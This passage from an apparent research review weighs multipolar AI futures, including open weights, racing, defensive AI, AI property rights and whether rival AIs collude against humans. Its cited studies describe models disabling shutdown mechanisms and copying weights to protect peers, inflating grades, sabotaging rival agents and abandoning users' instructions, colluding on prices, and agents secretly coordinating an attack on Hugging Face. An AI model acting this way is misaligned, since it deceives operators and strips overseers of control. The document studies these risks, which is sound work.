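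Buterin wants individuals to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, to protect them against persuasion. A slightly weaker AI might be enough to warn its owner about manipulation by a stronger one. Giving everyone such an AI quickly would be hard, but starting with the officials, politicians and programmers who make the main decisions would be more manageable.

### Who would build the defences

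Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replies that in the scenario's "race" ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If every superintelligence is misaligned, people have to rely on AIs that are their enemies for filters, sensors and advice. Demski adds that these AIs could fail to develop any defence that would stop them, or could build it badly.

Tom Davidson asked in the same discussion how AIs could hold back the crucial inventions without being caught. Developers could ask an AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts separately for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI should have found, the developers would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo thought this would rarely settle whether the AI was holding back, because experts disagree about priorities. An AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and people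 would not agree that this proved bad intent.

If one company did have an aligned AI, whether that AI could protect people would depend on how far it lagged behind its rivals. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month gap would be too much during very fast progress. He thought three months might be acceptable, but expected that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because both building physical defences and carrying out a takeover would take years. If a slightly weaker AI can defend people, only one of several companies needs to solve alignment, which Davidson saw as a reason not to merge them all into one project.

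Eliezer Yudkowsky was more sceptical. He asked why, if defensive AI tends to keep up with harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, or invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic. These examples are evidence more about people's priorities than about what technology can do, but they still count against the plan because it depends on people installing the filters.

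### Open weights

Buterin's argument is a safety reason to publish model weights. He thinks defence is hopeless mainly when one party gets far ahead of everyone else, and that spreading the technology keeps others close enough to defend themselves. Many opponents of open weights, by contrast, believe that defence is hopeless and that the only good outcome is for a responsible developer to reach superintelligence first. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that general hostility to open source is becoming riskier.

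Open weights would help defenders. A hospital or a small country could search its own software for flaws without a large company's permission, and nobody could cut off its access to a model running on its own computers. Researchers could also examine the model for hidden goals. Advocates also see open weights as a question of fairness. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the company Extropic, debated the risks of concentrated power and how open source affects who benefits from AI.

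But publishing a model's weights also gives them to attackers, and the publisher can't take them back. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favours exploring decentralised futures, accepts that widespread AI tools for biology and hacking could let many groups launch attacks that threaten civilisation. The danger depends on the defences in place. For example, a model that can design viruses would do less harm after cities had installed air filters and sensors.

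Open weights also do little to make AIs different from each other, since everyone who runs a published model gets the same flaws. In the ten-AI example, publishing weights may turn ten independent chances into something closer to one shared chance.

Access to an AI's weights does not provide computing power either. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments that run Agent-4 from its published weights know that the United States will still overtake them because it has far more computers. The United States tries to spread access in another way, by offering other countries a share of 15 per cent of its AI computing power to run Elara-3, an aligned AI, if they let inspectors visit their data centres. The countries that adopt Agent-4, which is misaligned, refuse, partly because they would still depend on the United States.

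Buterin doesn't think publishing weights justifies faster progress at the frontier. He still wants superintelligence to arrive later, and suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to delay it.

### The costs of racing and war

Having more developers may make each of them less careful. The AI Futures Project expects a close race to push companies to shift computing power from safety to capabilities. When Agent-4 appears in its scenario, OpenBrain devotes 3 per cent of its computing power to safety, and Elaris Labs, which makes Elara-3, devotes 7 per cent.

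In the ten-AI example, racing would lower each AI's 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If people need only one aligned AI, racing would have to cut that chance to about 1 per cent before ten AIs became as dangerous as one careful project. If they need two, a cut to about 5.5 per cent would be enough. The argument for many AIs can therefore hold despite much more racing if people need only one aligned AI than if they need two.

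Competition may also give the public earlier warning of what powerful models can do, because companies in a close race release them early to earn money. In the scenario, a released model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The outcry leads to closer government supervision and makes officials take the evidence against Agent-4 more seriously. One reader of the scenario doubted that four deaths would have so much effect, since people soon forget much worse events.

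War between AIs could also kill people whom the aligned AIs were trying to protect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this becoming a "civilian casualty", and accept that if long wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on one AI. In the ten-AI example, war would have to destroy humanity in about 85 per cent of the cases where people would otherwise be safe if one aligned AI is enough to protect them, or about 62 per cent if it takes two.

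Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn against simply encouraging more projects. They compare worlds in which power-seeking AIs already exist. Before such AIs exist, each additional project makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build them, and to detect and disable the dangerous ones. More varied AIs might also be harder to align, since a method that worked on one could fail on another.

### Which policies address which dangers

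A policy that makes one kind of disaster less likely may do nothing about another, or make it worse.

| Policy | One AI overpowers the rest | Many AIs share a flaw | Competition harms people | A few people seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish model weights | Helps others keep up | May spread the flaw | May speed up the race | Helps people who have enough computers |
| Train AIs in different ways | Makes rivals harder to defeat together | Helps directly | Little effect | Little effect |
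| Build defensive technology | Makes an attack less likely to work | Helps if flawed AIs don't build it | Helps in a war, but not when people lose their jobs | Helps if local authorities control it |
| Limit all developers | Helps others catch up with the leader | Gives researchers time to find the flaw | Reduces the pressure to race | Little effect, or harmful if a few people control the limits |
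| Allow only one project | Makes this more likely | Leaves everything to one AI | Ends the race if other countries agree | Makes this more likely |

Limits on all developers could protect people even if no AI were aligned, because ten misaligned AIs could not disempower humanity if human institutions were still stronger than all of them together. In the 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They also think competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so they would let companies keep competing within those limits.

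Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

Such limits would reduce the pressure to race, because a careful company would not fall behind by stopping. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. A common limit would also shrink the leader's head start, because the leader would have to wait at the limit until it could show that its safeguards were good enough, while its rivals could continue until they reached it too.

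The limits would need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without exceeding the limit.

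The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested some ways to check. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles for legislation, which include audits, evaluators who work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

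Checking would be harder between countries. Kokotajlo wants international coordination, and thinks a body like the UN Security Council would be much less dangerous than a single dominant power. A commenter replied that each of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its decisions. Buterin worries that armed forces would demand an exemption from any treaty, and regards groups close to the military as the main source of risk.

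Even if everyone obeyed limits on AI, AIs would still slowly displace people from work and government, because those below the limit could do most jobs more cheaply than humans.

### Human tyranny as a separate reason

Dividing power can be worthwhile even if every AI does exactly what it is told, because a person could use those AIs to take power from everyone else. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that concentrating power in one organisation also encourages a fierce struggle to control it, which ruthless people are likely to win. The winners could then impose their values on everyone permanently.

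The ten-AI calculation assumes that an "aligned" AI protects humanity in general. But an AI that was perfectly loyal to one government might protect only that government, and ten such AIs would not make ordinary people safe if the same president commanded them all. The risk of tyranny therefore depends less on the number of AIs than on how many independent people and institutions can refuse an order, and whether they have their own AIs to rely on when they do.

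Protection against tyranny can conflict with protection against dangerous AI. The easiest way to keep a model that can design viruses away from terrorists is to let only a few closely guarded companies run it. But then a would-be dictator would need to seize only those few companies.

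## Would rival AIs cooperate against humans or restrain one another?

People who expect AIs to join forces against humans and people who count on rivalry to restrain them agree that misaligned AIs will probably want different things from each other as well as from us. Those who count on rivalry hope that an AI told to supervise another will report the other's plots, or side with people in return for a reward. Those who expect a coalition, such as Yudkowsky, reply that AIs can make a deal without being loyal to each other, like the two nations that divide a tribe's land in *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*.

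One side therefore expects that as AIs improve, they will reach agreements with each other more easily, until those agreements include every strong AI and no humans. The other side expects AIs to keep distrusting one another, so that some will find humans better partners.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the dangers of many interacting AIs into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents that want the same thing get in each other's way. In *conflict*, agents that want different things fail to settle their differences. In *collusion*, agents cooperate in ways that people don't want. Being able to make binding promises would reduce conflict among AIs but also help them collude.

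### Why rivals fail to make deals

Because fighting is destructive, some deal is usually better for both sides than a fight. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a stock of computing power. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stock by fighting, whoever wins. A fight is then worth 50 per cent of the stock to A and 30 per cent to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent.

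The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why states may still go to war. One is private information. If A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will demand at least 70 per cent of the stock. If B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent, it will concede no more than 50 per cent. They could compare evidence, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength. A might also have to reveal a secret weapon to prove its case, and B could then prepare for it.

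The other reason is that the two sides may be unable to commit to an agreement. Suppose both agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but that B's growth will cut this to 20 per cent by next year. B could then reopen any agreement, and would concede at most 30 per cent to A. If A cares mainly about the long run, it does better to fight now for an expected 50 per cent, after losses from the fighting, although both would prefer a 60–40 split that lasted.

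A joint takeover makes both problems worse. The AIs can't openly test each other's strength without alerting people, and victory could suddenly change the balance of power between them. Whichever AI ended up with most of the factories could turn on the others. A weaker AI that foresaw this might prefer to leave humans in charge.

A distrustful AI might also attack its rival, as A does in the example. Distrust among AIs protects humans only if the distrustful AI asks people for help or leaves things as they are.

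### Where AIs might bargain better than states

Unlike states, two AIs might be able to check each other's intentions by reading each other's code. For example, a program could be written to cooperate with exact copies of itself and refuse all other programs. Two copies would cooperate, and neither could gain by changing its instructions, because the other would see the change and refuse. Yudkowsky's staple-maker and its inspector have different goals and different code, so their deal relies on a more sophisticated version of this idea.

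AIs can also be copied, and copies have reason to expect that they will choose alike. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

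Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define similarity as the chance, *b*, that the other player will change its move in the same way if you change yours. If both players are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation can expect

2*b* + 0(1 − *b*) = 2*b*

points instead of 1. Cooperation therefore pays when *b* is above one half. Standard game theory sets *b* at 0, which is why it recommends defecting, while for exact copies *b* is 1.

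The researchers then told nine language models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but not at all above that. Nobody had told the models to cooperate, and in their written reasoning they mostly cited self-interest. Cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players, as there would be in a coalition of several AIs.

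A third possible advantage is an enforcer that the AIs build together. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference enforcement makes. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games like the prisoner's dilemma with each other, and each was told to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

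| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round, with no help | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each player's past moves | 32% |
| Many rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts, but the experiment's software enforced them. The results show that models from different companies can make good use of an enforcer they have no reason to doubt, but not that they could build one while hiding it from people.

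Repeated play can sustain cooperation without an enforcer if the players expect enough further rounds. After each round in *CoopEval* there was an 80 per cent chance of another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two players who always cooperate can then expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points each. A player who defects at once, and meets defection in every later round, can expect only 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Language models seem inclined to cooperate in such games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four recent models from three providers and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But a takeover may have a last round, in which one AI can eliminate its partners without losing any future cooperation it needs.

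### Where AIs might bargain worse

Reading the weights of today's leading AIs doesn't show what they will do, though reading a short program may show what it will do. An AI could also show its partner one network and run another. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to overcome these obstacles. Until AIs can, they have to judge each other largely by words and behaviour, which are easy to fake.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) shows how easily a false label can change the way an AI treats another agent. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 could give resources to another agent that needed them. It did so 51 per cent of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, and 15 per cent of the time when the other agent was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a large effect, while the actual model had no significant effect. Kundu and colleagues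 similarly found that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

People could exploit this weakness. An AI looking for allies couldn't be sure whether a message from "another Claude" came from its developer's security team.

Even copies of the same AI may fight if they have different instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model shared a server. Each was told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's accounts and programs, and some disguised their malicious code as a rival's.

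The researchers ran 120 such episodes with each model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers gave up, abandoning their users' instructions.

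The truces support the view that AIs will learn to settle conflicts without an outside enforcer, and the contests show that they may do so against a user's interests. But all three agents were copies of one model, and the stakes were small. Anthropic cautions that more capable models are not always more cooperative, since its strongest ones often locked rivals out before agreeing to a truce.

Another experiment gives further reason to doubt that more capable AIs cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a task in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50 per cent.

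AIs that jointly built an enforcer would also have to trust it, because it would have to be strong enough to control them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that an improved AI would threaten the original in the same way that AIs smarter than humans threaten people. If so, AIs might be wary of a powerful enforcer for the same reason that people should be wary of AIs.

### Whether people might be the easier partners

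Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, objects to imagining all the AIs on one side and all the humans on the other. He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. To an AI, people are another group with their own goals, and it can compare their offer with a rival AI's.

An offer like Alexander's amnesty might not have to be very generous. Suppose a plot has a 30 per cent chance of success, and one AI in it would get a fifth of the winnings if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. That AI's expected share is 6 per cent of the winnings. People could win it over by reliably promising slightly more than that, or much less if it disliked risk.

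People may also be better able than a rival AI to keep a promise. Governments have courts and long records of conduct, and their strength changes slowly. A rival AI that doubles its abilities every few months may soon be able to ignore whatever it agreed to.

AIs may find it easier to reach agreements with one another than with people. If an AI expects to become far stronger than people, it may be unable to assure them that it will keep its side of a bargain. They might respond by shutting it down while they can, and the AI, expecting this, might attack first. People and AIs also have few obvious limits to agree on. Two countries at war can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI has no cities. Two AIs might settle on something like an equal division of computing power.

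People would have the most to offer while they still controlled the electricity, chips and legal rights that AIs wanted, so they have a reason to set up trustworthy ways of making deals with AIs early.

### Price-fixing in simulated markets

Price-fixing is closer to a plot against humans than most laboratory games are, because sellers who fix prices cooperate at the expense of outsiders. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing businesses, and told them to maximise profit over a long or short period. In each round an agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but it had no formula for how customers would respond.

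Two agents with long horizons ended up charging about 22 per cent more than the competitive price, and their explanations stressed the need to avoid price wars. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. Differences between the agents usually weakened the collusion:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
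| One with much market data, one with little | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results mostly support the view that rival AIs would restrain one another. Collusion weakened when the sellers had different time horizons or information, and it broke down when there were five of them. But models of different ability still colluded. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so one AI being ahead of another may not be enough to stop them from colluding.

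Communication between AIs may undo the protection that comes from having many of them. Anthropic put between three and eight profit-maximising agents in a similar market and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose, so one can't compare the size of the effect in the two studies.

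Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns ordinary pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

In all these cases the AIs were serving their owners, who would have welcomed the extra profit. An AI that joined a takeover would have to betray the people it worked for, so price-fixing is weak evidence about whether it would.

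### Whether models protect each other

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, comes closer to such a betrayal. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some tasks, a model had to grade another AI's work and had information that a low grade would lead to that AI's shutdown. In others, the model managed a server that held the other AI's weights. The models also had information about how well they had worked with that AI in the past, but nobody told them to protect it.

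All eight AI models tested sometimes disobeyed their instructions to protect another AI from being shut down. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the AI's weights to another server. They did this more often for cooperative AIs, but also for uncooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 per cent in some conditions.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models and found most of the effects in the same direction, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The models disobeyed their operators, but apparently not because they put AIs ahead of people.

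Some models favour their own model family over other AIs. Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven situations where they could comfort another AI, share resources with it or protect it from harm. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38 per cent of the time, and the others between 27 and 32 per cent. Claude and Gemini treated members of their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Groks worse. If such preferences lasted, they would fit Alexander's forecast of factions along company lines better than the idea of a single bloc. The researchers stress that they measured behaviour and can't say whether concern for the other AI caused it.

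The most serious case happened outside an experiment on cooperation, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 of the agents had found each other on a secret message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked their own success in the test to try out methods for the group.

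Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents joined out of a general inclination to help their peers. But the agents may also have thought of the whole group as themselves. They all came from one company and were trying to beat the same kind of test, so they had little conflict of interest to overcome in cooperating against people's wishes.

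### What would change each side's mind

No one instructed these agents to collude or protect each other. The cases differ in whether the agents' aims conflicted and in whom their cooperation harmed.

| Case | Did the AIs' aims conflict? | Who lost when they cooperated? |
|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing | Yes, each could gain by undercutting | Simulated customers |
| *CoopEval* | Partly, each could gain by defecting | Nobody outside the game |
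| Claude agents sharing a server | Yes | Users whose instructions the losers abandoned |
| Protecting an AI from shutdown | No | The operator |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Not noticeably | Hugging Face and OpenAI |

None of these cases involves AIs from rival developers, with conflicting goals, allying against people. Researchers could test for such an alliance with a three-player game between a human and two models from different companies. Each player would have its own goal, and any two could combine to take the third's resources. If all three possible alliances offered equal gains and the AIs teamed up with each other in about a third of the games, they would be treating the human as just another player. Teaming up in nine games out of ten, even when the human offered better terms, would be evidence that AIs naturally form a bloc.

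The case for relying on rival AIs to restrain one another would be weaker if models from different companies made secret agreements at their operators' expense and kept them even when they would have gained by breaking them. It would be weaker still if this behavior became more common with each generation of models, or if AIs learned to verify each other's goals by examining their weights. People might be able to use the same technique to check the AIs' goals, but only if they could understand the results.

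A coalition of AIs against humans would look less likely if more capable models kept reporting each other's plots for modest rewards, or if AIs' ability to fake evidence improved as fast as their ability to detect fakes. Failure to cooperate among today's models is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which is about superintelligences, but a lasting trend would be stronger evidence.

Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so even a well-designed game could give misleading results. If agents from two rival companies worked together on an attack like the one on Hugging Face, that evidence of cooperation would be much harder to dismiss.

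## Does rivalry among the strong protect the weak?

Suppose AIs become much stronger than people, but none of them rules the world and they never join forces against us. People would still own land, power stations and savings that AIs could use, and an AI might be able to take these by force. Those who expect rivalry to protect people think an AI would lose more than it gained by stealing.

### Why the strong might respect the property of the weak

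The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that sharing good laws with future machines matters more than sharing their values. He compared humans, once machines far surpass us, to retirees with few skills to sell but some property to live on. Someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices, people they liked, and safety from theft, and would hardly consult a survey of its people's values. If the machines used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and with us, Hanson thought, our property could buy us a comfortable place in their world.

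Some readers replied that the machines would exterminate us. In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson pointed out that the rest of society could already rob or kill its retirees but doesn't. Organising such an attack would take a lot of resources, and everyone who took part would have reason to fear being attacked next. Retirees also have ties to everybody else, so they would hear of the plan early and could resist it.

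*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how law could protect the weak even among agents that don't care about each other. Law is roughly a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim when a smaller group attacks. Anyone who wants to rob a minority therefore has to win over most of the powerful before someone reports the plan. The victims' safety depends less on their own strength than on the number of strong agents. If three AIs held half the world's power, they could organise a takeover far more easily than millions of AIs with the same total share.

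Assadi (2026) argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this protection could last even if human labour became worthless. Alaska's private and state-owned wealth comes to about $1 trillion, and the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take it. They don't, mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards and investment would collapse.

A simple calculation shows how large that fear has to be. Let *h* be the fraction of the world's wealth that people own, and *q* the extra chance that an AI later loses everything because the theft weakened property rights. If the AIs split our wealth in proportion to their own, each becomes richer by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Theft raises an AI's expected wealth only if

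(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) > 1, which means *q* < *h*.

If people own 60 per cent of everything, AIs gain from stealing it even at a 50 per cent risk of being robbed next, but if people own only 1 per cent, a 2 per cent risk is enough to deter them. This calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to the economy, both of which would make theft less attractive.

On this reasoning, people's property is safest when they own only a small share of the world's wealth. They might still live well, since 1 per cent of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would equal today's entire output. But they would have little say in how civilisation developed. The comfortable retirement Hanson describes could be a form of what Bales calls disenfranchisement, even if no AI stole anything or ruled the world.

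### Whether AIs would fear being next

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website, that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief. If AIs viewed taking from us the same way, *q* in the calculation above would be zero, and they would gain by taking even the last 1 per cent.

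They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can predict that humans would soon be in charge, even without knowing how the arrangement would end. The example applies best to a future in which people own nearly everything and AIs do nearly everything. It applies less well to one in which humans hold a share so small that it would hardly be worth the trouble of taking.

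Assadi names three rules that could replace the present system: one superintelligence owns everything, only agents with superhuman skill at coordination own property, or only AIs own property. The second would be hard to apply if AIs varied widely in that skill, because some would fall just short of any cut-off. Large differences in sophistication don't usually lead to theft within one legal system. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't steal from him.

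The third rule is more worrying because the line between humans and AIs is easy to see. The LessWrong essay warns that such a line would let AIs expect each other's support without conspiring. AIs could also see robbing humans as a special case, which would give them less reason to fear being robbed next. The essay therefore favours a wide variety of machines and part-machine humans, all living under the same laws. Hanson similarly warned against treating "uploads", human minds copied onto computers, as property or taxing them especially heavily.

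The comparison with retirees is also too favorable because most people love someone old and expect to be old themselves. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell how much of retirees' safety comes from law and how much from compassion. AIs may lack that compassion, but many will face something like old age as newer models overtake them. Like retirees, these AIs have an interest in keeping their savings secure, which Assadi also discusses in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). That interest protects people only if the same rules secure both the old models' savings and ours.

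### Giving AIs something to lose

Today's AIs own nothing, so a court can't fine them, and their owners can delete them whether or not they behave. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that misaligned ones can pursue their goals openly instead of deceiving us. An AI that wanted more computers could then earn the money to buy them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops a similar proposal using a game between humanity and an AI. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

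A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

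The calculation treats a trade in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth *δ* times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth

3/(1 − *δ*),

which exceeds 5,000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. A one-in-a-thousand chance before each trade that the other side attacks first would have the same effect. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with trade, each side should attack if it expects the other to. They see legal rights partly as a way for people to show that they intend to cooperate.

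The game behind this argument has only two players, and adding rivals could strengthen the argument. In a world of many AIs, if one attacked humanity, the others would lose their trade with us, which gives them a reason to stop it. But each might prefer to leave the fighting to someone else.

Rights could also help an AI grow rich enough to stop needing us. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement that AIs report how they use their computers. They would not give AIs a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. These limits would work only while someone was strong enough to enforce them.

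### Trade, force and the Goldilocks zone

An AI in Bales's Goldilocks zone is strong enough to dominate people and still has something to gain by doing so, such as protection from being switched off or the use of their labour.

Even in this zone, force may be a poor way for the AI to get what it wants. People could retaliate with the AIs they still controlled, and in a world of several powerful AIs they might find allies among the attacker's rivals. Hiring people avoids that danger and gives them a reason to keep the peace, since they would lose income by fighting. Bales doesn't conclude that AIs would always choose trade. Whether the zone favours trade or force is an open question, and an AI could use wealth and economic pressure to control people without violence.

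Bales is unsure whether there is a zone in which an AI can control humanity but still needs people. If AI improves gradually, AIs should pass through it. But any AI able to control humanity might already be too capable to need people. Uneven abilities make the zone more plausible, because an AI could be excellent at hacking and still need people to repair its machines. Its domination might then end once it could build good enough robots, though it might still want people's land and energy.

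However, trade might do most to keep the peace between people and AI if there were only one advanced AI. Bales cites economic research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many countries can make war more likely, because no single partner is essential. By analogy, if many AIs could get nearly everything they needed from each other, losing their trade with people would hardly matter to them.

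### When wages don't cover the cost of living

People might still find work after AIs become better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage. An AI might similarly hire people to maintain its computers so that it could use every chip for something more valuable.

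Comparative advantage guarantees only that some wage would benefit both sides. Suppose an AI could do a person's daily work for $5, including the value of the other work it would have to give up. No employer would pay the person more than $5. If food and shelter cost $15 a day, the person can't live on the wage, even though taking the job is better than earning nothing. Competition among AIs would push the wage up towards $5 but not beyond it. It might also raise the price of food, since AIs would be bidding for the land and energy needed to produce it.

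Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull a plough, but for most of them the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the outcome depends on which resource the AIs lack. If they lack chips, which people can live without, they could hire people and pay them in food or energy. If they lack energy, they could save it by doing the work themselves, and would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

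People who own enough shares or land would not need wages. But Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that if AI takes most jobs, people with few savings could be left unable to support themselves. Secure property rights would not help people without property unless a government taxed the owners and shared out the money. A reader commenting on *Give AIs a stake in the future* doubts that this support would last, because groups that lost all their economic power, such as Europe's aristocracies, have rarely kept their political power.

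### How rivals divided Africa

In 1880 European states controlled roughly a tenth of Africa. By 1914 they held about nine-tenths, and only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. No European state ruled the world, and several were preparing for war with each other.

Their rivalry often sped up conquest, because each government feared that another would take whatever it left. Agreements limited the fighting between them. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments set rules for claiming African coasts, and no African ruler took part. A treaty signed in Brussels in 1890 restricted the sale of modern guns across much of the continent. Europeans thus respected each other's claims while ignoring those of Africans, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to respect each other's claims while ignoring those of humans.

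Strong states had also become able to conquer weaker ones with few losses. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000. Being useful didn't reliably protect people either. In the Congo, agents of King Leopold of Belgium wanted villagers to collect rubber and took hostages to make them do it.

Rivalry among the strong helped some weaker states for a while. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, bought rifles from several European countries and defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence, but it invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and neither Britain nor France stopped it. Morocco stayed independent partly because the European powers could not agree on who should control it. Britain dropped its objections to French control in 1904 in exchange for France accepting British control of Egypt.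 Germany dropped its objections too in 1911, in exchange for land in central Africa, and France took over most of Morocco the next year.

### What happened to Cortés's allies

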